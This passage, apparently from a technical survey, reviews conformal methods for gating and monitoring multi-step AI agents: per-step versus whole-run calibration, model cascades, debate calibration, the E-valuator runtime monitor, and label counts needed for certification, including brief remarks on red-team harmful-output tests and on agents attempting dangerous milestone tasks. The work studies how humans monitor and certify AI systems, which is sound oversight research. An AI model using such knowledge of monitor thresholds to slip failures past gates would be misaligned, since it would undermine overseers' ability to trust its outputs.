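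The version with the shorter lists guarantees the second limit only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the calibration set grows. The variant splits the calibration data to get an exact guarantee for both stages, but this requires knowing a lenient enough retrieval threshold in advance. Xu and colleagues had to estimate this threshold from the data.

### Separate thresholds without separate budgets

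*ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage its own threshold but does not divide the error budget. The system answers queries on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. To find drugs for diseases caused by a certain protein, it follows two links. Many true links are missing from these databases, so the system predicts them with a neural network and uses a threshold at each link to select which predictions to keep.

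ConRAD limits the average share of right answers that a query misses. If the limit is 10%, queries return at least 90% of their right answers on average.

Horchidan and colleagues first tried the union bound on queries with three links, giving each link a third of the allowed error. With a target of 90%, the system found 97.6% of the right answers, but only 23% of the answers it returned were right. The thresholds were looser than necessary, and the wrong items that passed one link led to more wrong items at the next.

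ConRAD instead sets all thresholds with a single number η between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the threshold at each link is the η-quantile of that link's calibration scores. Setting η to 0.8 might give thresholds of 0.82 at one link and 0.77 at another, which allows for networks that score on different scales. Raising η makes every threshold stricter or leaves it the same, so it can remove answers to a query but never add them.

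This one-way relation makes it possible to use conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to any loss between 0 and 1. ConRAD chooses the largest η for which

(1 + sum of the n calibration losses) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next query as a total loss. If ConRAD could tighten one threshold while loosening another, the loss could go up or down, and this argument would no longer work. Because of this restriction, the search may miss a better combination of thresholds.

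To return fewer answers, ConRAD tries six patterns of thresholds, such as strict at early links and loose at later ones. It calibrates each pattern on 2,000 queries and keeps the one that returns the fewest answers on another 2,000. This choice slightly favours patterns whose thresholds came out too strict by chance, so the guarantee for a pattern fixed in advance does not strictly apply to the chosen one. In the experiments, the share of right answers found fell short of its target by at most 5.5 percentage points. Chance alone can easily explain a shortfall of one or two points in a single setting, and a larger one in the worst of many settings.

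For the clinic, a limit on an average share can be misleading. If the search for policy clauses misses 10% of the relevant clauses on average, it might miss all of them in a tenth of requests, or one clause in ten in every request. If one missing clause is enough to make a run fail, the failure rate is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. With at most m relevant clauses per request, any miss costs at least 1/m, so

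P(at least one clause missing) ≤ m × average share missing

If a request has up to ten clauses, the clinic has to keep the average share of missing clauses below 0.5% to be sure that at most 5% of requests lack at least one.

### The largest score in a pipeline

PASC, which Kotte published in May 2026, scores each run by the highest nonconformity score of any stage. This applies the reduction from the robot planner KnowNo to another setting, replacing the lowest probability with the highest nonconformity score. KnowNo's multi-step guarantee covers several stages jointly, although Kotte writes that KnowNo does not handle joint coverage.

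Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in news sentences, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. The calibration set had 1,000 sentences and the test set 500. The table shows how often all three stages were within their thresholds.

| Target | Separate calibration | Union bound | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
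| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte emphasises the middle row, where PASC has the highest coverage and all three methods have the same average set size of 1.083. But the theorem also implies that, with 1,000 calibration sentences and no tied scores, coverage at a 90% target should be at most 90.1% on average. A method that wastes less of its error budget than the union bound should have coverage closer to 90%. Ties may explain the excess, since PASC chose the same threshold in all five random splits of the data. The equal set sizes are also less informative than they seem, because the paper gives the same figure for the third stage alone.

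At the 80% target, PASC falls short by 3.4 points. With 500 test sentences, part of this could be chance, but one of Kotte's checks suggests that the test sentences are harder than the calibration sentences, which would violate exchangeability. At a 95% target, the first stage alone covered 90.6% of the test sentences. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random 200 times, average coverage was 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

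With separate calibration, 86% of test sentences in Kotte's breakdown by difficulty passed all three stages at the 90% target, and the check gives the same 86% for the first stage alone. Almost all of the shortfall therefore comes from the first stage, not from errors accumulating along the pipeline. The uneven budget split of 9%, 0.5% and 0.5% is another warning sign, because it reached only 83.4% coverage although the union bound guarantees 90% for exchangeable data.

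### When "covered" does not mean "correct"

A bigger problem is that the scores in Kotte's experiments use the model's own top prediction, although the theorem refers to the right answer at each stage. For the first stage, the score is one minus the probability of the tag that the model predicted, whether or not that tag is right. KnowNo instead scores the right action, which it takes from the calibration labels.

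Suppose the clinic's model assigns probability 0.98 to a wrong diagnosis code. The right code then has a probability of at most 0.02, so its nonconformity score is at least 0.98, and the case would probably count as a miss in calibration. Under Kotte's definition, the score is 0.02, and the case counts as covered.

With such scores, coverage is the share of sentences that the gate accepts. The 96.4% means that the pipeline would go ahead with 96.4% of the test sentences. It does not measure how many of them the pipeline got right. Kotte also applied the thresholds to Twitter and Wikipedia text without recalibrating. PASC kept 100% coverage on both, which Kotte presents as robustness. By the method's own acceptance rule, 100% coverage means that the gate accepted every sentence, including Twitter posts full of names that were new to it.

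The theorem still holds, and the clinic could use PASC by scoring the right answers instead. The published experiments give little evidence of how well this would work.

### A run score with audited failures

ToolChain-CRC, by Opoku and Banahene, ties its guarantee to observed failures. It is meant for agents that retrieve documents and call other programs. At each step t, the system computes a risk score S_t between 0 and 1, for example one minus the confidence of the search, or 1 if a program returned an invalid result. It combines the scores into

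S = 1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2) … (1 − S_T)

Three steps with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give a run score S of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.16. Either one very risky step or many slightly risky ones can make S high. This is the formula for independent failures, but the guarantee does not require independence, since the gate uses S only to rank runs from safe to risky.

An audit determines which steps actually failed in each calibration run. It can rely on a person, a program with fixed rules or a set of known right answers. If every step either passes or fails, a run fails when at least one of its steps does. The gate accepts runs with a score of at most λ, and the loss is 1 for a failed run that the gate accepts and 0 for any other run.

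Conformal risk control then sets λ, here as the largest value for which

(1 + number of failed runs that the gate accepts) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 audited runs and a 5% target, the clinic can raise λ as long as the accepted runs include at most 49 failures. By the theorem, the probability that a new run is accepted and fails is then at most 5%, provided that complete runs are exchangeable. As with KnowNo, the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. The 5% bound holds on average over calibration sets.

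The theorem requires only one verdict per run, whereas KnowNo requires the right action at every step. Verdicts on single steps still help to find the cause of failures. The choice of audit matters because the guarantee covers only what the auditor counts as a failure. If an automatic checker overlooks outdated policies, the certificate does not cover failures that involve them.

The gate accepts or rejects a run at its end, though the agent can often stop earlier. The combined score never falls as steps are added, so a run that exceeds λ at step 8 will still exceed it at step 20, and stopping at step 8 doesn't change which runs are accepted. (ToolChain-CRC also has a separate alarm for stopping runs, with its own guarantee.) But if the agent makes a payment at step 12 and the score first exceeds λ at step 15, the rejection comes too late to prevent the payment. The gate suits the clinic's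 agent well because that agent sends its form at the end.

### Failures that the final answer hides

Opoku and Banahene argue that a check of the final answer is not enough, and prove it with an identity:

P(accepted, run failed) = P(accepted, final answer wrong) + P(accepted, final answer right, earlier step wrong)

Controlling the first term on the right does not limit the second. Suppose the clinic's agent sends forms for 900 of 1,000 requests without help. Twenty of the forms are wrong, and another 40 are right even though the agent relied on last year's policy, which happened to have the same criteria for those patients. Checking the forms would reveal errors in 2% of the requests, but the agent acted on a wrong step in 6% of them.

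A clinic that cares only about wrong forms can ignore the 40 and calibrate on the forms alone. The clinic in the example counts the 40 as failures because next year's policy may use different criteria.

Opoku and Banahene's theorem holds for any risk score, including one that ignores the earlier steps. They conclude that the score has to include those steps, but the identity is about the labels. If the clinic scores only the final form but audits whole runs, the joint error over whole runs still stays within the target. However, such a score separates good runs from bad ones less well, so the gate will usually have to stop more runs. It may also break down sooner when conditions change.

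To test changed conditions, each experiment starts with stable data and then makes retrieval harder. Some also make the other programs less reliable. The agents are scripted and do not call a commercial language model. Three of the experiments use SQuAD, a public collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The target for the joint error is 8%, and the table gives the joint error after the change.

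| Experiment | Final answer only | Run score | Full ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of programs | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval of SQuAD passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering with a check of sources | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live loop with retrieval and a counting program | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The middle column shows the rule that the theorem covers. The full method also adjusts for changing conditions by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The simple run score would have been enough in the first three experiments, but in the live loop it let through nearly three times the permitted errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because the new runs were no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

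A better score can also reduce the number of interventions. In the question-answering experiment, the run score stopped 55% of runs, compared with 59% for the final-answer score, and let through less than a tenth as many failures. In the retrieval experiment, however, the run score led to interventions in more cases, 68% compared with 45%.

### The error rate among accepted runs

Opoku and Banahene call the quantity they control "accepted-trajectory risk", which sounds like the error rate among accepted runs. It is the joint error.

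Joint error and selective risk differed greatly in the live loop. After the change, full ToolChain-CRC intervened in 86.4% of tasks, so it accepted 136 out of every 1,000. Its joint error was 5.5%, which met the 8% target. But that means 55 of the 136 accepted tasks failed, a selective risk of about 40%.

The gate still helped, since retrieval failed in 91% of the tasks after the change and an agent without a gate would have failed on at least as many. But keeping the selective risk at 8% while accepting the same share of tasks would require a joint error of about 1.1%. Opoku and Banahene recommend reporting the intervention rate along with the risk, which lets a reader calculate the selective risk.

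### Calibrating what several agents agree on

Some systems have several language models discuss a question before acting. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, calibrate only the models' joint result. They had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. Over four rounds, each model stated a probability for every option and saw a summary of the others' reasoning.

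The system averages the three models' probabilities for each option. If the models give option A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its joint probability is 0.7. An ordinary conformal gate then uses one minus this average as its score, and an empty prediction set leads to a full review.

Calibration uses only the final average, so the individual models can be badly calibrated and can influence each other in any way. Wang and colleagues argue that a system of agents should be calibrated on this composed output. Their argument is convincing for multiple-choice questions, where only the chosen option counts. But for the clinic's agent, calibrating only the final output would again fail to detect correct forms that rest on a wrong step.

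Agreement among the models was a poor sign of correctness. Of the questions on which they disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. After the last round, there were 586 such cases among 4,158 test questions. With α = 5%, the prediction set had more than one option or none in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have asked a person. The gate added only two wrong single answers. The system would therefore act on about 108 wrong answers, a joint error of 2.6%, which is within the limit.

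Simple thresholds on the highest probability, or on how spread out the probabilities are, caught about as many wrong agreements as the conformal method. The conformal method's advantages are therefore its guarantee and the short list of options it gives the person, not better detection. The guarantee holds only if the round is chosen in advance, so it does not cover a system that stops at the first round in which one option is left.

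### When to use which design

For a fixed pipeline that needs one certificate, a whole-run score is usually the better choice, and it removes the need to divide the error budget among the steps. If errors rarely overlap, however, it gains little over the union bound, and the practical advantages of a separate error level for each step may matter more.

One advantage of calibrating each step separately is that the clinic can reuse gates. Suppose it has a second agent that books appointments and also starts by opening the patient's file. If both agents open files for the same kinds of requests, the clinic can calibrate that gate once and use its level in both sums. When the clinic replaces the model at one step, the other gates remain valid if they were calibrated on correct paths and the new model's correct outputs look like the old one's. With a run score, the clinic has to score whole runs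 again for any new part.

ConRAD is similarly limited because each query shape needs its own calibration. For a new shape, Horchidan and colleagues suggest using the union bound until there is enough data. The system also cannot handle queries with an open-ended number of steps, because it uses a fixed number of thresholds. Recalibration does work when a part changes. After they swapped in a weaker neural network and recalibrated, the share of correct answers found was never more than 1.7 percentage points below its target, although the best precision on three-link queries fell from 93% to 70%.

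Separate levels can also show where errors come from. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) does this for pipelines that predict a number. Suppose one model estimates how many sessions a treatment will take, and a second model turns this estimate into a cost. The second model's prediction is off by $200 when it is given the true number of sessions, and by $900 when it is given the first model's estimate. The method attributes $200 of the error to the second model and the remaining $700 to the first.

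It then takes a high quantile of each component over past cases and adds the two to get the margin around a new prediction. If the first component exceeds its quantile with probability c and the second with probability d, the interval contains the true cost with probability at least 1 − c − d, by the union bound. If the first component grows over time while the second stays the same, the clinic knows which model to retrain. The method requires records of the true number of sessions, and the interval tends to be wide because the two components rarely reach their limits together. Zhang and colleagues therefore also test smaller margins on separate data. If none of these margins passes, they take this as a sign that the models need retraining.

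A developer who scores whole runs can still diagnose which steps fail. In the live loop, Opoku and Banahene's audit found that retrieval failed in 91% of tasks after the change and the counting program in 55%. These figures have no guarantee of their own, but a developer needs them only to decide what to repair first.

The clinic can also combine the two designs. Errors in the steps that read the same scanned file probably overlap, so those steps could share one score with a level of 2%, and the form-filling steps could share another with a level of 3%. If the clinic calibrates each block on runs in which everything before it was correct, the union bound over the two blocks limits the error rate for the whole run to 5%. The clinic can then replace the form-filling model without recalibrating the part that reads the file.

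## Guarantees when a run can stop or escalate at any step

The gates described so far mostly check an output once, at a point fixed in advance. Many agents check repeatedly and stop as soon as a check succeeds. For example, the clinic's agent might search the patient's file for up to five rounds to find a diagnosis code. After each round it computes a prediction set, and if the set contains only one code, it enters that code.

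Suppose that at each round, taken by itself, the set lacks the right code in 10 of 1,000 requests. An agent that always waits until round 5 enters a wrong code in at most 10 requests. An agent that stops at the first one-member set can be wrong on 10 requests after round 1, on 10 others after round 2, and so on, up to a total of 50. Further searching might have corrected many of these errors. The bound for round 5 therefore doesn't cover an agent that can stop earlier, because each earlier round gives it another chance to accept a wrong code.

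Whole-run calibration can handle this if each round counts as a step. The right code is then in all five sets with the chosen probability, including the set from the round where the agent stops. But the agent has read little in the first round, so that round may require a low cutoff for all the others. Several recent methods therefore treat each stopping point separately.

### Escalating through stronger models

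In Conformal Cascade, by Dou and colleagues, a question moves up through K increasingly strong models, or tiers, until one of them produces a one-member set. Each tier has its own threshold at level α. The cascade then satisfies

P(a tier accepts a one-member set and the answer is wrong) ≤ Kα

To prove this, let A_k be the event that tier k is the first with a one-member set. If A_k occurs and the answer is wrong, the right answer is missing from tier k's set, which happens with probability at most α. The events A_1, …, A_K are mutually exclusive, so the total error probability is the sum of K such terms, which is at most Kα. Passing a question on costs money but causes no error by itself.

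The tiers' errors can add up to more than α, even though each question ends at only one tier. The level at tier k limits its misses over all questions, and all of these misses may fall on the questions it accepts. Suppose each of two tiers has a level of 10% and accepts 500 of 1,000 questions. If each gets 100 of its 500 wrong and has no other misses, both stay within 10% of all questions, but the cascade is wrong on 20%.

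The bound drops to α under an assumption that Dou and colleagues call selection preservation. For every tier k,

P(right answer in tier k's set | cascade ends at tier k) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this probability is 80% at both tiers, so the assumption fails.

Some failures seem likely in practice, because the cascade accepts only sets with one member, and these usually contain the right answer less often than sets with several.

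Dou and colleagues tested cascades of two models from each of four families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Phi) on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how often the right answer was missing from the set at the tier where the cascade ended. With α at 10%, this rate was at most 12% for 65 of the 72 combinations of family and benchmark and never above 13.8%, below the theorem's bound of 20%.

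The results are roughly consistent with selection preservation but do not prove it. The measured rate combines both tiers, so a rate of 10% could come from 15% at the first tier and 5% at the second, and the logs do not contain the separate rates. Some low rates also come from useless sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate science questions, the rate was zero for all four families, and the small models accepted no questions.

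A few results count against the assumption. If it held at both tiers, the combined rate could exceed 10% only by chance. For Gemma on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, the rate was 12.8% over 9,830 test questions, which is about five standard errors above 10%, even after allowing for random variation in the calibration sample. Dividing the target by K is safer. Whole-run calibration over the tiers would also give a bound of α without the assumption, but the sets would be larger.

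### What happens at the last tier

If the strongest model's set still has several members, the cascade answers anyway, with the most frequent answer in that set. The theorem does not cover these answers. Dou and colleagues describe them as rare, but their results on the exam questions of AGI-Eval are an exception. The small Phi model passed every question to the larger model, and the cascade answered only 45.7% correctly. The measured miss rate was zero, so every one-member set held the right answer, and all the errors came from answers the theorem does not cover. The larger model alone would have answered 51.0% correctly. The clinic should send such cases to a person, so that the bound covers everything the agent acts on.

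The cascade was more accurate than the best simple threshold rule in 49 of the 72 comparisons, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17. Differences ranged from a gain of 4.6 percentage points to a loss of 4.5. But Dou and colleagues used accuracy on the test questions to pick the best of 15 settings for the cascade and the best of 12 for the simple rules. Some of the 15 settings also accept sets with two or three members, where the bound on wrong answers no longer applies. The comparison therefore shows what each approach can achieve with hindsight, and is weak evidence of how a cascade with a fixed error level would perform.

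The savings also vary. At a level of 10%, the small Llama model settled 96% of the questions in an easy reading test, 31% of MMLU and none of the harder MMLU-Pro. If the small model costs 1 per question and the large one 2.7, the average cost is

1 + 2.7 × (share of questions passed on)

This is less than 2.7 only if the small model settles more than 37% of the questions. On MMLU, the Llama cascade cost 2.86 per question and got 75.1% right, compared with 74.8% for the large model alone.

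### Dividing the budget over turns

A single model can also gather more information before it answers. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents MiCP, a method for two such systems: one that repeatedly retrieves documents, and a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches.

After each turn, MiCP samples 15 answers from the model and groups those with the same meaning. The run stops if most samples agree, with a spread below that turn's threshold. MiCP then returns every answer from the turns so far whose share of the samples passes a second threshold. If a run uses up all its turns, MiCP adds the label "Can't Answer" to the returned answers.

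With probability at least 1 − α, the set is meant to satisfy the following condition:

- if the right answer would appear among the samples of any turn, the set contains it;
- if it would appear in none, the set contains "Can't Answer".

A model that never finds the right answer can meet this condition by always continuing to the last turn. The condition is still useful if the clinic uses a gate and acts only when the set consists of a single real answer. If that answer is wrong, the set contains neither the right answer nor "Can't Answer", so the condition has failed. The joint error is therefore at most α. The gate never acts on runs that use up all their turns, because their sets always include "Can't Answer".

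The turn thresholds have to prevent runs from stopping before the right answer has appeared. Let c_t be the share of still-active questions for which it has appeared by turn t, and c the share of all questions for which it appears in any turn. Of the active questions without a right answer so far, turn t may stop a fraction α_t. The levels must satisfy

(1 − c_1)α_1 + … + (1 − c_T)α_T ≤ (1 − c)α

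Suppose α is 10% and the right code eventually appears in 800 of 1,000 requests. The right-hand side is then 20% × 10% = 2%. If 50% of the active requests lack the right code after turn 1 and 40% after turn 2, levels of 2% and 2.5% reach this limit exactly, since 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 2%. At most 20 of the 1,000 requests then stop too early. The answer cutoff may lose the right code in up to 80 more (10% of the 800), so the total is at most 100 requests, or 10%.

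Zhou and colleagues search over many ways to divide the budget. The guarantee still holds because they choose the division on 300 questions and compute the thresholds on 300 others.

Their proof also leaves out runs that stop at turn 1 although the right answer would have appeared at turn 3. The budget can cover these runs because its limit on early stops already includes them, as in the count of 20 above. A more serious problem is that the same 300 questions determine the stopping thresholds and then, given the resulting stops, the cutoff for answers. A new question has no influence on the stopping thresholds, so it is not quite exchangeable with the calibration questions. Using separate questions to set the stopping thresholds and the answer cutoff would avoid this.

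The shares c_t and c are also estimates, and the proof makes no allowance for their error. With 300 questions and a true c of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, enough to change the budget by more than a tenth. (The paper also computes the turn thresholds from the spread of the answers but writes the stopping rule with the share of the most common one. The proof needs the same measure in both places.)

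In tests on five question-answering datasets, with three models and at most three turns, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all settings, so these flaws may matter little in practice. The average number of turns usually fell from 3 to between 2.5 and 2.9. The lowest average was 1.8, with Qwen3.5-9B on questions built from templates, while GPT-4o-mini saved no turns on one dataset. The ReAct agents averaged between 2.5 and 2.8 turns.

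Stopping early made the sets smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons and larger in 5. Average set sizes ranged from about 2 answers to 43, so a gate that requires a single answer would often have to escalate.

### Betting against a run

The clinic may also want to stop a run as soon as it seems to be going wrong. A common way to do this is to use a verifier, a model that scores the run so far after every step. Suppose the verifier gives a low score at 20% of the steps in runs that will succeed and at 60% of the steps in runs that will fail. If scores at different steps are independent, flagging every run with at least one low score would flag 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, of the twenty-step runs that will succeed.

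*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the scores into a statistic that behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the run will fail. Each step multiplies the money by the new score's probability in failing runs divided by its probability in successful runs. A low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a high score by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Step | Score | Multiplied by | Money |
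|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | high | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | low | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | low | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | low | 3 | 40.5 |

If the run is good, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays until the money reaches 20 still expects to have at most 1, so this can happen in at most one good run out of twenty. In general, by a result known as Ville's inequality,

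P(money ever reaches 1/α | run is good) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the clinic would flag the run in the table at step 5. The clinic can check after every step of a run of any length without dividing α among the checks.

The scores do not have to be independent. In general, the money after step t is

M_t = p_fail(s_1, …, s_t) / p_success(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_1, …, s_t are the scores so far and the two functions give their joint probability (or density) in failing and in successful runs. Among all statistics with this kind of validity, M_t has the highest expected logarithm in failing runs, so it tends to detect them early.

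In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with logistic regression, so the game is only approximately fair. When they used a variant of Ville's threshold with these estimates, false alarms exceeded the limit on four of six datasets. E-valuator therefore applies whole-run calibration to a separate set of only successful runs, setting its threshold from the highest value M_t reaches in each. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, at most a fraction α of successful runs ever trigger a flag.

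This step is still needed even if the verifier's scores are accurate probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a case in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 succeed in the first group and 500 in the second. Someone who flagged every run with at most a 1% chance of success, hoping for 1% false alarms, would flag about half of the successful runs.

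In tests with two tool-using agents and a reasoning model, E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets and caught at least as many failures as the other methods that stayed within it. The verifiers were weak, with scores between 0.59 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

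### False alarms and accepted failures

E-valuator limits how often the clinic interrupts good runs, but the clinic's 5% target is for bad runs that get through. A limit on false alarms does not restrict those. For example, a monitor that never flags anything has no false alarms but accepts every failure. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, E-valuator with a 40% limit on false alarms flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones, so 22% of failures got through even with this generous limit.

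Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can swap the two hypotheses. The gambler then bets that the run will succeed, and the gate accepts a run only if the money passes a threshold calibrated on failed runs. This limits the share of failing runs that the gate accepts, which relates to the joint error as follows:

P(accepted and failed) = P(run fails) × P(accepted | run fails)

If 20% of the clinic's runs fail without a gate, accepting at most a quarter of those failing runs keeps the joint error within 5%. If the clinic does not know its failure rate, it can accept at most 5% of failing runs, which is enough even if every run fails. The bound then still holds if the failure rate rises, as long as the new failures produce scores like the old ones. However, good runs without enough evidence in their favour go to a person.

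ToolChain-CRC, whose run-level gate does bound accepted failures, also includes an alarm that can stop a run before its final answer. Opoku and Banahene update the alarm after each retrieval or tool call. They base its validity on a supermartingale, a process whose expected value, like that of the gambler's money, never rises under the hypothesis being tested. This argument limits unnecessary alarms but doesn't bound accepted failures, so the clinic would still need the run score to control them.

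After an alarm, Opoku and Banahene let the agent abstain, escalate to a person, retrieve again or call a safer tool. Abstaining or escalating cannot add accepted failures, but retrieving again can, so the calibration runs must include the same retries.

### Bounding the error at the moment of stopping

Another approach estimates how likely the current answer is to be right and acts once a lower bound on this probability is high enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, do this for four-round debates between language models like those in *From Debate to Decision*. After each round, their system reduces the debate to two numbers: the average probability of the leading answer and its margin over the second. It then finds the k most similar calibration debates at that round and computes

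L = share of them with a right answer − bias allowance − √(ln(Tm/δ) / 2k)

Here T is the number of rounds and m the number of values tried for k. The bias allowance covers differences between the new debate and its neighbours, and the last term covers chance. The system uses the k that gives the highest L. It acts in the first round in which L reaches 1 − α, and if no round does, it asks a person. The joint error is then at most

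β = δ + α + ε_act

where δ is the probability that some lower bound is too high, and ε_act covers information lost by describing a debate with only two numbers.

Unlike in the cascade, α is not multiplied by the number of stopping points. A cascade tier bounds its misses over all questions, whereas L bounds the chance of error in the situation where the system acts. Since each debate stops at most once, the overall chance of error is an average of these chances, not their sum. Only δ has to cover all the looks, and it enters the formula through a logarithm.

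This advantage depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The bias allowance must be large enough, and ε_act, which Wang and colleagues set to 2%, must cover the lost information. They acknowledge that the guarantee is not distribution-free and that their checks can only reveal bad assumptions.

Their settings would also be useless at the clinic's target of 5%. δ = 3% and ε_act = 2% already add up to 5%, which leaves α = 0, so the system could act only if it were certain. Even if all 512 debates in the largest neighbourhood had right answers, the allowance for chance would limit L to about 92%. The smallest target at which the system could ever act is therefore about 12.7%.

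The experiments used much looser targets, from 22% to 77% on six benchmarks. On every benchmark, the target was higher than the error rate of the final debate answer, so a system that always gave this answer would also have met the target. On the four largest benchmarks, the system acted on 28% to 84% of questions and was right on 89% to 97% of those. It acted wrongly on only 2.3% to 4.4% of all questions.

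Wang and colleagues emphasise that this is 9% to 12% of the permitted error. But they had chosen each target so that the system would use at most 10% of the permitted error on part of the training data, so a figure near 10% is expected. They also tuned a plain threshold on the leading answer's probability to act as often as their system, and the two differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. They acknowledge this and see their system's benefit as letting the user state an error budget first, instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

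## How many labelled examples each route needs

The clinic can certify its agent with one threshold for whole runs or with twenty thresholds for single steps. Both routes can give the same 5% guarantee, but they need very different amounts of labelled data. The number of labelled cases needed is easiest to calculate when the agent's gates are already fixed and it makes no errors on those cases.

### Error-free labels

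If an error rate is p or higher, n independent cases are all free of errors with probability at most (1 − p)^n. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is below p, the clinic needs enough clean cases to push this probability down to δ:

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

With p and δ both at 5%, the ratio is 58.4, so 59 clean runs are enough to certify the whole agent. A run is clean if the agent never acted on a wrong step. Steps where the agent asked for help need no label, since they cannot add to the joint error.

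For small p, the number of labelled examples needed is close to ln(1/δ)/p, or 3/p at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to tests for harmful outputs. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none on a benchmark of 313 prompts. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

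Under the union bound, the level and the δ of each of the clinic's twenty gates are both 0.25%. The count is then ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9975), or 2,394 clean labels per step. If every step has its own sample, that makes 47,880 labels. In general,

labels per step ≈ (T/ε) × ln(T/δ)

and the total is T times that. Splitting the error level multiplies the count per step by twenty, while splitting δ only doubles it. An agent with forty steps would need 5,345 labels per step and 213,800 in all. The whole-run count would still be 59.

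### Allowing some errors

A good agent often fails a test that allows no errors. If the clinic's agent fails on 1% of requests, it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Allowing a few failures makes a good agent more likely to pass, but the test needs more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates programs trained by reinforcement learning, lists the number of runs needed to certify a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. The other columns give the number of runs needed for the clinic's 95% confidence and the chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes a test of that length.

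| Failures allowed | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% confidence | Chance of passing at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 77 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 93% |
| 5 | 184 | 208 | 98% |

The clinic has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it plans for 59 runs and extends the test to 93 after a single failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

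Certifying each step separately makes this problem much worse. If each gate errs on 0.05% of requests and no errors overlap, the agent again fails on 1% of requests. Each gate then has about a 30% chance of making no errors on 2,394 labelled examples, and there is practically no chance that all twenty gates will do so. For a 95% chance that every gate passes, the clinic would have to allow up to 12 errors per gate and collect about 10,200 labels for each, more than 200,000 in total. The same agent has a 96% chance of passing a whole-run test that allows up to four failures in 181 runs.

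### One clean record for all the steps

Guaranteeing the error rate of each of the twenty gates separately takes 47,880 labels. The clinic needs only a guarantee on the sum of those error rates, which takes far fewer labels.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, worked this out for safety software that engineers can test only in parts. (Where whole-system tests are possible, they can be long. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 0.1% at 99% confidence.) Let q_t be the error rate at step t, and suppose the clinic labels n cases for each step, all drawn independently. Then

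P(no errors at all) = (1 − q_1)^n × … × (1 − q_T)^n ≤ e^(−n(q_1 + … + q_T))

If the error rates add up to 5% or more, the right-hand side is at most e^(−0.05n), which drops below 5% at n = 60. So 60 clean labels per step, or 1,200 in all, show with 95% confidence that the twenty-step agent's error rates add up to less than 5%. By the union bound, the chance of any error in a live run is then also below 5%, however the errors depend on each other, as long as the step inputs come from correct paths.

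Checking every step of 59 complete runs takes about as many labels, 1,180. The pooled record gives only a loose bound on any one gate, which could still err on up to 4.9% of its inputs. But if the clinic replaces one gate, it can reuse the nineteen old records and combine them with 60 new clean labels. It must not keep trying new gates until one passes. If nineteen gates are perfect and five candidates for the last place each err 5% of the time, there is about a 21% chance that at least one candidate will pass its 60 labels without an error.

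Tests of single steps can support a much stronger guarantee if the bad event requires every step to go a certain way. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. In a published evaluation, two Gemini models tried each of four milestones ten times and failed every time. Under the paper's assumptions, these forty failures limit the probability of passing all four milestones in a row to about 0.006%, at 97.5% confidence. The risk that the agent eventually completes the task stays below 1% for 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

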